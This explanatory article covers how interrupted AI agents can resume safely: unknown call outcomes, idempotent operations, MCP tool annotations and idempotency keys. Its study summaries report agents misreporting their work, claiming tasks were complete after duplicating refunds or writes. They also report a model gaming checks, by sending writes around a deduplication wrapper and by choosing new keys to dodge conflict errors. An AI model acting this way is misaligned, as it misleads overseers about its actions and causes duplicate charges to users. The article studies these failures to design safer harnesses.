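# Restart safety for AI agents: when interrupted work may resume and when a person must review it

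## What happens when an agent is interrupted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It is restart-safe if it can stop at any moment, whether by accident or on an operator's command, and start again without repeating, losing or corrupting work it has already done in the outside world. Restarting an agent that only reads documents and drafts summaries causes a short delay. An agent that sends messages, moves money or changes records can stop after it acts but before it records the action, and the restarted agent then has to decide what to do next without that record.

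The problem is much older than language models. It and most of its remedies come from distributed systems, the part of computer science that deals with programs cooperating over unreliable networks. Agents add one complication, because a model chooses the next step and may write a different request on the second attempt.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or querying a database. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message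 for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

Two features of this loop matter for restarts. First, the model never contacts an outside service directly. It produces text, the harness turns the text into a request, and a service that often belongs to another company makes the change. Any such change outside the agent is a side effect. Second, the model keeps nothing between queries. Codex sends the conversation with every query, so the model can take its earlier actions into account only through text that the harness has kept. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores this text in a log outside the harness. When a harness fails, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event, but the log holds only what the old harness wrote before it failed.

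An agent handles complaints for an online shop. A customer writes that part of a $400 order arrived broken. The agent is supposed to read the complaint, look up the order, refund $150, email the customer about the refund and close the ticket. The payment service treats every refund request as new, and it would accept a second $150 refund because the two together come to less than the $400 order. The agent's process crashes around the time of the refund.

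### Ordinary interruptions

The simplest interruption is a crash. The process runs out of memory or its machine fails, and it ends with no chance to save anything. A planned restart happens when an operator installs a new version or moves the agent to another machine. The process usually gets a warning and a short time to finish its running work.

Many agent systems handle even an ordinary restart badly. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examined the code of agent systems packaged for deployment in containers and found that 37% of those that need durable state lose it when restarted. Keeping the state does not guarantee that the work continues. Among systems that run work in the background, 88.5% ship no mechanism for resuming an interrupted run, though about half of these preserve their saved state. In all eight production-server deployments where the code was clear enough to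 tell, a restart allowed less time than the running work needed to finish. Because these findings come from code, they describe what would happen on a restart but don't measure how often it has happened.

In a timeout, the process keeps running but the harness stops waiting for a reply. The request may still be on its way. A similar problem arises in larger systems, which spread their runs over many worker processes. If a supervisor gets no response from one worker, it gives that worker's run to another, but the first worker may just be slow and still running.

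These failures can look alike from outside. In an early version of Anthropic's service, a bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and a dead container "all presented the same" to the engineers. In the later version, if the container that runs the model's code dies, the model receives an error message from a tool call and decides whether to try again.

An error in a program the agent wrote can interrupt its work even when no machine or network fails. Many agents write short programs that make several tool calls in a row. Suppose the complaints agent writes one that refunds a customer, sends an email and closes the ticket, and a misspelled field name raises an exception at the last step. The refund and the email have already gone out. The model receives the error and corrects the spelling, but the corrected program starts again from the refund.

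Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined 13,988 recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps backed by databases. They found 1,897 blocks of code that had failed after at least one call that writes data. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the writes again. Repeating a write is sometimes harmless or even necessary, so they replayed a random sample of 200 cases and compared the databases before and after. In 143 cases, they could both confirm from the database that part of the failed block had taken effect and judge the outcome. In 30 of those, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run, which is 24.6% when weighted to the whole collection (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rest deleted user data or made a new, incorrect write, such as an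 order for a product nobody had asked for.

That figure should not serve as a forecast for a current agent, because nearly all the confirmed cases come from one shopping app and the rate was lower for models released in 2025 and 2026 (14.6%) than for older ones (29.5%). However, the agents' own code produced these faults without anyone injecting them.

It is harder to measure how interruptions end in practice. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) graded the public evidence on 50 agent harnesses, runtimes and research systems. Only 19 of its 128 reports from real use describe a full recovery. People write up failures more readily than uneventful recoveries, so the true share of full recoveries is probably higher.

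### Where the process dies

Restarting an agent means starting its process again, resuming means continuing the run from saved state, and retrying means sending a particular call again. A restarted complaints agent can resume without trouble up to the refund. Whether it should retry the refund depends on when the old process stopped. In this example, the harness saves the result of each call when it arrives and writes nothing before then.

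| When the process dies | At the payment service | Last saved entry | Right next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request leaves | Nothing has happened | Order lookup | Send the refund |
| While the request is in flight | Nothing yet; the request may arrive or get lost | Order lookup | Depends on whether it arrives |
| After the refund, before the harness saves the result | The customer has $150 | Order lookup | Send the email |
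| After the harness saves the result | The customer has $150 | Refund | Send the email |

In three of the four cases, the new process finds the same record, which ends at the order lookup. The refund may have gone through, may still be on its way, or may never have been requested, and these situations require different actions.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) divides the same stretch of time into five parts, because it separates cases where the process dies before the service's reply reaches the harness from cases where it dies after the reply arrives but before the harness stores it. The distinction matters for testing. A kill on a timer stops the program at whatever point it has reached, so a tester who wants to stop it after an effect occurs but before the effect is recorded has to place the kill there deliberately. For the restarted agent, the two cases are the same, since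 a reply held only in the dead process's memory is lost.

A harness can narrow the gap by keeping a journal, where it records its intention to make each call beforehand and the result afterward. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, uses these records to classify crashes. If no intention was saved, the request was never sent. If an intention was saved and there is proof that sending had not begun, the runtime can safely drop the call. In every other case the outcome stays unknown, and a missing response, a timeout or the death of the process never counts as evidence that nothing happened.

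Better records on the agent's side do not completely close the gap. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which a ledger prevented duplicates after a crash. But without a further step that compared the ledger with the outside service, all 100 cases in which the crash came after the action had taken effect remained ambiguous, because the ledger alone could not establish that a first refund had been made.

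*Nexus* (2026) tested the case in the third row of the table. Its test job had six steps, each with an effect on an outside service, and the experimenters killed the agent's process just after the service had committed step three but before the call returned. They ran the job 24 times under four recovery configurations. Every run eventually produced the correct final output, but the service recorded 174 effects instead of the 144 that 24 clean runs would have left. Checking only the output would have missed the 30 duplicates. One configuration kept a guarded journal and paused at the step with the unknown result. Nothing further happened during the pause, but the caller then told it to retry without finding out what the first attempt had done, and the six runs in that configuration produced six duplicates.

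### Lost requests, lost replies and delivery guarantees

A call has an unknown outcome when it has gone out and nobody has learned whether it succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) stress in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that "unknown" describes the agent's information, not the state of the world. The customer either has the $150 or does not, even if the agent doesn't know which.

The ambiguity arises because a call needs two messages, a request and a reply, and the network can lose either. In both cases the agent receives no reply, but the money has moved only if the reply was the message lost. The request can also be delayed and take effect after the agent has stopped waiting, which is called a late commit.

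Even a more capable model cannot tell from a timeout message whether a request was carried out, because the message does not contain that information. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing and mail, where a timeout produced the same message whether or not the service had carried out the request. When two situations differed only in whether the request had been carried out, the agent's first action after the timeout matched 87% of the time. It matched 82% of the time across two runs of the same situation, so the agents were not picking up any difference. They also usually failed to notice duplicates afterwards, reporting the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect.

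The classic statement of the difficulty is the two generals problem, which Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published in 1975 and Jim Gray named in 1978. Two generals must attack a city at the same time, but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first sends a time for the attack but cannot know that it arrived. The second sends a confirmation but cannot know that it arrived either. Further confirmations do not help, because the sender of the last message to get through would have acted the same way had it been captured. Any plan that works must therefore work without that message. The same argument removes each earlier message in turn, until the generals would have to coordinate with none at all. The refund is an easier problem because only the agent, not the payment service, needs to be certain of the outcome, and one reply that gets through is enough. But if no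 reply arrives, the agent still cannot tell whether the refund was made.

*Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes the same limit in a system built at Xerox that let a program call a procedure on another computer as if it were local. If the call returned, the system guaranteed that the procedure had run exactly once. If the call failed, the procedure had run "either once or not at all", and the caller was not told which, or whether the other computer or the network was at fault.

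Engineers describe such promises by how many times an operation may run. Under at-most-once delivery, it runs once or not at all. The caller does not repeat a request whose outcome is uncertain, so the customer may never get the refund. Under at-least-once delivery, the caller repeats the request until a reply arrives, so the customer may get $300. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* documents an at-least-once system, which relies on remote procedures giving the same result however often they run. The refund does not meet that condition. The shop wants exactly-once delivery, but the caller cannot achieve it alone over a network that loses messages. The service has to help, for instance by recognising repeated requests.

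Birrell and Nelson's system could recognise some repeated calls. Each call carried an identifier containing the calling machine, the calling process and a rising number, and the receiving machine discarded copies of calls it had already seen. But a machine that restarted used fresh identifiers so that its new calls would not be mistaken for old ones. If a program crashed, restarted and made its call again, the call was therefore executed a second time. A restarted agent that retries the refund would likewise issue it twice unless something preserves the refund's identity across the restart.

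The system also set no time limit on calls and waited as long as the other machine kept responding to its probes. Agent harnesses commonly do set limits, so a call can commit after the harness has stopped waiting for it.

### What a restarted agent can do

Database designers have long dealt with transactions whose outcome is temporarily in doubt. All the participants in such a transaction run a shared recovery protocol that resolves the doubt. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a third-party tool runs no such protocol, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool offers some way to settle it. Meanwhile, the agent, or the harness on its behalf, has to decide what to do next.

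The agent can continue, but it must guess whether the first refund request went through. If it sends the refund again and the first request succeeded, it pays the customer twice. If it assumes the refund is done and moves on to the email, it may promise the customer money that was never sent.

The agent can first query the payment service for recent refunds on the order. This resolves most lost replies if the service supports such a query and returns up-to-date results. A refund still in progress will not show up, and Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem without a known limit on the delay.

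The agent can undo the refund and start again. Here, that means charging the customer $150. If the refund never happened, the shop will have taken $150 from a customer who complained about broken goods.

The agent can instead stop and ask a person. This takes time, and the duplicates in the *Nexus* experiment suggest that it helps only if the person finds out what happened before telling the agent to continue. The question also has to survive the next restart, but two in five of the systems in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* that pause for human input lose the paused run when the process restarts.

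## Which operations are safe to repeat

A restarted agent can safely repeat an operation that is idempotent, which Pat Helland defines in *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* (ACM Queue, 2012) as "Acting as if used only once, even if used multiple times." Looking up the order is idempotent, but refunding it is not, because a second refund costs the shop $150. If f(s) is the state of the world after operation f runs in state s, then f is idempotent when f(f(s)) = f(s) for every s.

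Helland's examples show that the wording of a request can determine whether it is idempotent. Withdrawing $1 billion is not idempotent, but processing withdrawal XYZ for $1 billion "if not already processed" is. Baking a cake from a shopping list is idempotent only if the money spent doesn't matter, so anyone applying the definition has to decide which effects count. Helland excludes log entries, memory fragmentation and server load because they don't matter to the application's purpose.

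### Six classes of operation

| Class | Definition | Step in the example | After an unknown outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Returns information and changes nothing that matters to the task | Read the complaint; look up the order | Repeat |
| Naturally idempotent | Sets a result that a second run leaves as it is | Set the ticket's status to "closed" | Repeat, unless someone else may have changed the same thing |
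| Conditional | Takes effect only if a stated condition still holds | Close the ticket only if its version is still 7 | Repeat; if the service refuses, read the ticket |
| Repeatable only with a key | Acts on every request, unless the service recognises an identifier it has seen before | The refund, at a service that accepts keys | Repeat with the same key |
| Reversible but not repeatable | Acts on every request, but a second action can offset it | The refund, at this shop's service | Find out what happened |
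| Irreversible | Acts on every request, and nothing can take it back | Email the customer | Find out what happened, or ask a person |

The refund appears twice because its class depends on whether the payment service can recognise a repeat, which this shop's service cannot.

Conditional operations rely on a version number that the ticket system raises with every change. Suppose the agent sends a request to close version 7 of a ticket and gets no response. If the first request succeeded, the ticket is now at version 8 and the system rejects the repeat. If the first request is delayed, the repeat succeeds and the system rejects the original when it arrives. Either way the change happens at most once, so the technique is useful even for changes that are not idempotent, such as adding $150 to a customer's store credit. However, a rejected repeat doesn't prove that the first request succeeded,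 because a colleague may have edited the ticket in the meantime. The condition should check the version rather than the status, because a ticket that was closed and reopened is "open" again but has a higher version number.

Whether an operation can be undone is separate from whether it is safe to repeat. Deleting a file is idempotent, since a second deletion changes nothing, but it may be impossible to undo. A harness therefore has good reason to ask a person before the first attempt, but sending the same deletion again after a timeout is much less of a concern.

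### The retry rules of the web

Most online services receive requests over HTTP, and each request uses a method, such as GET or POST. RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard (RFC Editor, 2022), defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, as GET is. It defines a method as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. Jena's draft standard for idempotency keys repeats this definition. All safe methods are idempotent, and so are PUT, which replaces a record, and DELETE. POST, the usual method for creating something or starting a payment, is neither safe nor idempotent.

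The definition covers an operation's effect, not its reply. The first DELETE may return a success code and the second "not found", although the record is gone in both cases. An agent that reads the second reply as a failure will misreport its own work. By contrast, the designers of NFS version 3, an older protocol for sharing files over a network, class some operations as non-idempotent simply because a second attempt may fail, according to the text reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Duplicate request cache*.

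According to the summary of the retry rules in ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, a client should not automatically repeat a non-idempotent request unless it can determine that this particular request is safe to repeat or that the original never took effect. A proxy, which passes requests along for others and has less information about them, must not repeat such a request at all. Under RFC 9110, a client also should not automatically retry a failed automatic retry. Fielding (2017), an editor of the standard, explained that the same advice in an earlier version applied only to retries after a dropped connection.

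The method is an imperfect guide to what a request does. Nottingham, another of the standard's editors, noted in an earlier draft on retries that many GET requests on the web have side effects and that some sites even need browsers to retry POST. He concluded that no web application can count on a request arriving only once. Conversely, developers often send long searches by POST even though a search changes nothing. The IETF, which sets internet standards, has defined a new method, QUERY, for these searches so that software can repeat them automatically.

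### Cases that test the definitions

An agent deletes a customer's saved address labelled "Home", but the service's response is lost. The customer then saves a new address under the same label, and the harness deletes it when it retries the request. The deletion is idempotent, but the definition of idempotence only covers two runs with nothing in between. In *Faux idempotence*, engmark writes that an attempt to apply X twice usually ends up as X, Y, X, where Y is outside the programmer's control. Closing the shop's ticket carries the same risk. If the customer replies and reopens it, a repeated close request hides the reply in a closed ticket. Deleting by a permanent identifier that the service never reuses protects the new address, and making the close request conditional on the ticket's version protects the ticket.

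Making an operation idempotent can introduce a different error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting agents to outside services, gives the example of an `add_item` tool that takes a shopping basket's identifier and a product code. If each call adds one unit, a retry leaves two in the basket. The identifier does not prevent this because it identifies the basket, not the addition. A tool that sets the quantity to one avoids the duplicate, but if the customer has meanwhile raised the quantity to three, the retry puts it back to one. Additions by several people give the same total in any order, whereas setting the quantity can overwrite someone else's change. Trofimov and Novikov use a similar pair, incrementing and deleting, to argue that no single scale from safe to dangerous can describe an operation.

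A sequence of idempotent steps may not be idempotent as a whole. Suppose the complaints agent closes an open ticket in two steps. It copies the current status into a "previous status" field, then sets the status to "closed". Repeating either step right after it runs changes nothing. But if the harness replays both steps after a full run, the first step replaces "open" with "closed" in the "previous status" field, and the ticket no longer records its original status. A harness that correctly labels each call as idempotent can therefore still do damage by restarting a whole procedure.

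Repeating a read can fail if the first read changed something the task depends on. If a service reveals a one-time login code only once, a crash after the first request leaves the restarted agent without the code. Similarly, if the complaints agent looks only for unread messages, and fetching a message marks it as read, a crash just after the fetch can leave a complaint permanently unseen. Neither operation is read-only in the sense used here. NFS counts a read as idempotent even though it may update the file's last-access time, which is reasonable unless a program uses that time to decide which files to delete.

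A read can also be safe to repeat and still mislead. Helland accepts any value that the record legitimately had between the request and the answer. A service that answers from a lagging copy may not meet that standard, so a lookup just after the refund can show no refund. The agent can safely repeat the lookup, but it should not issue another refund based on that result.

Whether a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands is safe to repeat depends on the command. `ls` lists files, `mkdir -p reports` creates a folder only if it is missing, and `echo done >> log.txt` adds another line on every run. The effect of `./deploy.sh` depends on the script's contents, which the harness may not have read. Tools that run any database query have the same problem. The harness can classify each command, keep a short list of commands known to be read-only, or treat the whole tool as unsafe to repeat. The short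 list is the most practical option because a command missing from it only causes a delay.

### How a harness learns the class

An agent's harness often has no access to the HTTP method behind a tool. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server offers named tools and the harness calls them. Over HTTP, MCP sends even a plain lookup as a POST request. Server authors can instead describe a tool's behaviour with four annotations, explained on the official MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

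| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value to assume if absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Calling again with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open range of outside parties | True |

Under the current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, server authors need not supply these annotations, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The protocol's designers decided to call every annotation a hint. According to the blog, developers should rely on deterministic controls for real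 safety guarantees.

Even accurate hints leave out much of what recovery needs. `idempotentHint` covers the first two classes in the table of operations, but no hint covers conditions, keys or ways to undo an action. Trofimov and Novikov note that a tool which accepts an idempotency key can declare this only among its inputs, so the harness has to learn it separately for each tool. `destructiveHint` is particularly easy to misuse. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer can accurately set the hint to false for an email tool, even though a repeat call sends a second email. A harness should therefore not assume that a non-destructive tool is safe to retry.

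Jidoka, a framework for building agents in Elixir, puts the classification in the agent's own code. Its *Idempotency And Safety* sets out five classes of operations. The classes matter most when the journal shows that the agent intended to make a call but has no result for it.

| Jidoka class | Intended use | If the journal has no result |
|---|---|---|
| `pure` | Lookups and calculations without side effects | Run again |
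| `idempotent` | Calls that are safe to repeat, often with a key | Run again |
| `dedupe` | Calls that are safe but expensive to repeat | May run again; a recorded result takes priority when there is one |
| `reconcile` | Work whose status only the outside system knows | Hand the call to the application to investigate |
| `unsafe_once` | Charges, sends, deletions and one-way deployments | Refuse to retry and return an error |

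Jidoka also checks the last class before the agent runs. If a developer declares the refund as `unsafe_once` but attaches no control to it, Jidoka won't compile the agent's plan. A control is code that can allow the operation, block it or pause for a person's approval. The check catches a developer who recognised the danger but forgot to add a control. It doesn't test whether the control is adequate, so one that always allows the refund would pass. It also doesn't catch a developer who never declared a class, because Jidoka then treats the refund as `idempotent` and would repeat it after a crash.

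### Missing and wrong labels

Trofimov and Novikov collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from servers in MCP's official registry that responded in July 2026. They found at least one hint on 74.0% of the tools, largely because a single publisher supplied 45.0% of them and set all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints and only 30.3% had all four.

Annotations were missing more often in other samples. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random and got 195 of them to start. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. Every server with tools had annotated either all of them (72 servers) or none (122), so in this sample nothing can be inferred about a particular tool from its lack of annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*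 (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools.

Measuring wrong labels requires reading the tools' code, which Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did for a sample from the official registry in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. About 5.4% of the destructive tools that their automatic scan had flagged were labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. Including tools that the scan had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%. Some of these labels may be correct, because the protocol's definition allows a tool that only adds something, such as one that sends an email, to count as non-destructive.

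Correct labels have little effect if the harness ignores them. Yao and colleagues also traced the default settings of 41 open-source agent applications and development kits. In 39, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, and 32 had no approval step for ordinary tool calls. These findings concern approval before a call, so they do not show how the software treats `idempotentHint` after a failure.

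A tool's written description is also weak evidence for a model trying to infer the tool's class. In the sample of 1,856 tools, only 7.00% of descriptions contained any security guidance. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) urges marketplaces to reject tools that fail to disclose consequential side effects.

### The default for an unlabelled tool

Because so many labels are missing, many of a harness's retries will depend on its default for unlabelled tools. MCP treats such a tool as one that changes things and is unsafe to repeat, while Jidoka treats it as safe. Ice, a framework for calling programs on other machines, is a precedent for the cautious default. According to ZeroC's *Automatic Retries*, Ice never repeats a failed call unless it can guarantee that the server has not received it, or unless the application has declared the call safe to repeat. RFC 9110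 has nearly the same two exceptions.

Retrying a call whose outcome is unknown costs less on average than stopping to find out only if p × q × D is less than S, where p is the chance that the tool is unsafe to repeat, q is the chance that the first call took effect or still will, D is the cost of a duplicate, and S is the cost of stopping. Suppose a duplicate refund costs $150, stopping costs $5 of staff time, and half of all calls with an unknown outcome took effect. Retrying then costs less only if p is below about 7%. In 40 code repositories whose tools Yao and colleagues listed in full, 319 of 1,519 tools were destructive, or 21%, which is three times that threshold. This share is only a rough estimate of p, since some deletions are safe to repeat and some non-destructive additions are not.

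The main argument against caution is that most tools do nothing dangerous, and people who face constant questions stop reading them. Yao and colleagues estimated that if applications asked for approval before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share of destructive cases running without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also be asked about 82.6% of cases involving tools that the scan had wrongly flagged as destructive, up from 32.5%.

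That objection is much weaker for retries. An approval rule applies to every call, whereas a retry rule applies only after a call whose outcome is unknown. Even then, the harness may be able to query the service or prove that the request was never sent before it has to ask a person. Jidoka's default is easier to defend when developers write all their own operations and know how each one behaves, but it still allows a payment to be repeated if a developer forgets the declaration.

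By default, the harness should therefore not automatically repeat a call to an unlabelled tool. It can safely let a label from an untrusted server add restrictions, since a false warning only causes a delay, but it should not let the label remove any. Operators can reduce these delays by classifying the tools themselves, starting with those that only read data. The complaints agent has only five steps to classify, and someone who knows the shop's payment service would classify the refund correctly without a label.

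## Idempotency keys and who names the operation

If the shop moves to a payment service that accepts idempotency keys, the harness attaches an identifier to the refund request, and the service uses it to recognise a repeat. This works only if the retry carries the same key as the original. Ordinary software can easily send the same key because it runs the same code again, but a model may write the call differently the second time.

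### How a key works

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key and saves it with the request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, part of the documentation for a large online payment service, suggests a long random string and advises against using personal data such as an email address.
2. The service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service records it, makes the refund and stores the result with the key.
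3. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result and makes no second refund.
4. If the same key arrives with different arguments, the service returns an error.

After a restart, a harness that saved the idempotency key for a refund can safely resend the request with that key, whether or not the first request took effect. Li proves this for any service that executes at most one request per key. Every copy of the request carries the same key, so at most one takes effect, and resending until a reply arrives ensures that one does. The proof also requires the service to keep the key for as long as a copy might arrive, but Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours.

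The harness has to save the key before it sends the request, because a restarted process would otherwise generate a fresh one.

The service can crash too. If it crashes after moving the money but before storing the key, a repeated request will move the money again, so it should commit the key and the refund in one database transaction. When the money moves through another company's system, one transaction can't cover both, so the service has to pass a key to that system.

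The stored result describes the first attempt and may be out of date. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, specifies that a repeated request gets the original response even if the system's state has since changed. If a colleague at the shop has reversed the refund in the meantime, the agent will still receive "refunded $150".

The first version of Stripe's interface saves the outcome once execution begins, even if it is a server error, and returns it to every retry with the same key. A new key would start a new operation, which is safe only if the failed one moved no money. In the second version, Stripe responds to a retry by trying to finish the failed work and return an updated response.

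The check on arguments catches a key that is reused for a changed request. Suppose the agent refunds $150, crashes, and then requests a $15 refund under the same key. Without the check, the service would return the stored success, and the agent might tell the customer it had refunded $15 when it had refunded $150. With the check, the service returns an error because the request changed, but someone still has to work out which amount was right.

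### Two requests at once, and a key that comes too late

Two copies of a request can arrive at the same time, for example when a supervisor gives a slow worker's run to a second worker. If the service checks for the key in one step and records it in another, both checks may find no key, and the service may issue both refunds. The service therefore has to check for the key and record it in a single step that can succeed for only one request.

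| Moment | Worker A | Worker B | Refunds made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the refund with key K; the service claims K and starts work | | 0 |
| 2 | Waits | Sends the refund with key K; the service finds K claimed but without a result, and returns a conflict error | 0 |
| 3 | Receives "refunded $150" | Waits | 1 |
| 4 | | Sends key K again and receives the stored "refunded $150" | 1 |

Stripe does not save the conflict error as the result for the key, so the second worker can safely try again.

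An idempotency key first sent with the retry doesn't prevent a duplicate, because the service has no key on record for the original refund and treats the retry as new. According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is justified when either the service guarantees that this particular key will prevent a second effect of the original request, or there is proof that the original has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. A key added late doesn't meet the first condition, and a timeout is not the proof that the second requires. In Li's trial of keys on every write, agents retried 432 delayed requests with their original keys and caused no duplicates. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of the retries caused duplicates.

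A key also doesn't help if the service ignores it. *UndoBench* (2026) attached keys to every operation that changed data, but only three of its test endpoints tracked them. When a reply was lost, the rate of successful recovery rose from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer at one of those three endpoints. It stayed at 0% for a service agreement renewal at an endpoint that did not track keys. Across all tasks, the rate rose from 42.8% to 53.5%, a gain that could be due to chance.

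### Who should choose the key

Without keys, a service may be unable to tell a retry from a new request. *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, by Amazon engineer Malcolm Featonby, gives the example of a customer who sends two identical requests to launch a virtual server. The second may be a retry, or the customer may want two identical servers. Amazon therefore prefers the caller to supply a unique identifier that makes the intention explicit.

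With an agent, either the model or the harness could act as that caller, since the model decides that a refund is due and writes the request, and the harness sends it. The model could supply the key as one of the call's arguments. The harness could instead derive the key from the call's place in the run, such as "third call", or from a hash, a short code computed from the call's content. Each method fails after a different kind of change.

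| What happens after the first refund | Key from the model | Key from the place in the run | Key from the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds a step before the refund and runs everything again | No duplicate if the model reuses the key | New place, new key, second refund | Same key, no duplicate |
| The model rewords the note attached to the refund and sends it again | The service returns an error if the model reuses the key | Same key, different arguments, so the service returns an error | New key, second refund |
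| The customer is owed another $150 for a second broken item | Paid if the model makes a new key | New place, new key, paid | Same key, never paid |

### Keys from the model

To reuse a key, a model has to recognise that the call it is writing is the same operation as an earlier one. Liu and colleagues tested this in an easy setting, where the prompt gave the original key and explained that reusing it was safe. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, reused the key in all 40 trials. They then added a second, invalid key to the prompt. When they labelled it "Alternative key string", Luna still used the right key in 39 of 40 trials. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10 of 40, retried with the invalid key in 11, and left the task unresolved in 19. Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes. The tests covered four simple software tasks with the models'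 reasoning switched off, so they do not establish how often this happens in practice, but they do show that a stray key in a log or an example could mislead a weaker model.

Agents in Li's trial rarely changed the key when they retried. Only two retries carried a new key, one of them made by adding "-retry1" to the old key, and both created duplicates. *When to Cross the Rubicon* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which studies duplicated effects after a crash, found a much higher rate. According to Trofimov and Novikov, its agents regenerated the key in 29 of 66 recoveries, or 44%. The difference may arise because an agent that has only timed out can still see its earlier call, whereas a crash may remove the call from the conversation. The Rubicon study also included 30 live runs, in which agents reported completion despite duplicated effects. It found that the scoring program of τ²-bench,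 a test of customer service agents, accepts a duplicated refund. It proposes that the software that runs the agent should control each operation's identity.

Trofimov and Novikov tried model-supplied identifiers on naturally occurring failures. They replayed 17 episodes from their AppWorld study, each up to the point where the agent's code had failed. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, then continued the work. It could send its writes through a wrapper that took an operation identifier, returned the stored result if the identifier was already in use, and reported a conflict if the arguments had changed.

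Of the 17 recoveries, 6 included a harmful action without the wrapper and 5 did with it. The model had sent 503 of its 823 write requests around the wrapper, so the experimenters next blocked every write that bypassed it. The model then used the wrapper, but 7 recoveries included a harmful action. In the two additional cases, the harmful writes had all gone through the wrapper, either under new identifiers or as mistakes that didn't repeat earlier writes. In a further test, the experimenters assigned the identifiers for the failed code themselves. The wrapper reported three conflicts when the model tried to repeat finished work, and the model avoided each one by choosing a new identifier.

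The pilot covered only 17 episodes with one model and one prompt, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The conflicts are still informative, because a model that treats a conflict as an obstacle can retry with a new key if it is free to choose one, and the original key then can't prevent a duplicate operation.

### Keys from the place in the run

The harness can compute a key from the call's position without the model's help. The obvious method is to number the calls in order, but one extra call near the start shifts every later number.

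*Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) describes a more careful idempotency key for agents that write programs. The key combines the call's position in the code's structure, the parallel branch it runs in, and the number of times that position has already run in that branch. Changing a comment, reformatting the code or adding steps at the end leaves the keys of finished calls unchanged.

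The harness makes three checks when the model rewrites a program that has failed partway. Before running the new program, it confirms that every finished call is still in its old position with the same code. During the run, it compares a hash of each call's arguments with the saved hash and stops if they differ. It also keeps a list of what each position has already sent. If a loop that has made three identical payments now tries to make a fourth, the harness blocks it by default because the same content has already been sent, even though the key is new.

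In tests, 22 rewritten programs that produce images and video passed the first check. They reused the results of 258 finished calls and repeated none of those calls. In a live test with six parallel image requests, the agent made 7 paid calls instead of 12.

The drawback is that the harness rejects some harmless rewrites. In one case, a model wrote a program to generate four images, and the last request failed. The model repaired the program by moving the image request into a separate function, an ordinary way to tidy code. The move changed the request's position and therefore its key, so running the repaired program would have meant paying for the finished images again. The harness stopped the program before it made any calls.

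Jiang and colleagues prove that no key computed from a call and its immediate surroundings can avoid this trade-off. If the key stays the same when the call moves, it can't depend on position, so two identical calls in different places share a key and one wrongly receives the other's result. If the key distinguishes those two calls, it must depend on position, so moving a call changes its key and the harness no longer recognises it. For payments, failing to recognise a call is better than confusing two calls, provided that the harness then stops the program, as theirs does. A harness that ran the unrecognised call instead would pay twice.

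### Keys from the content

A content key is simple to build and already common. The AWS toolkit for Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs, builds one by combining the function's name with a hash of the request or of parts the developer selects. This works when a queue delivers the same message twice, because the two copies are identical. But a model asked to write a refund request again may change the wording of a note or the format of a date, which produces a different key if the hash includes that text.

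Trofimov and Novikov estimated how well content keys would have worked in the AppWorld recoveries. The 30 harmful recoveries in their sample contained 132 harmful writes. For each write, they checked whether the agent had already made a successful call to the same function with the same arguments. They compared arguments in three ways. The strict version required every argument except login details to match. The lenient version ignored six optional settings, and the loosest compared only the fields that identify the object, the quantity and the amount.

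| | Strict | Lenient | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful writes matched, of 132 | 100 | 104 | 118 |
| Recoveries with every harmful write matched, of 30 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
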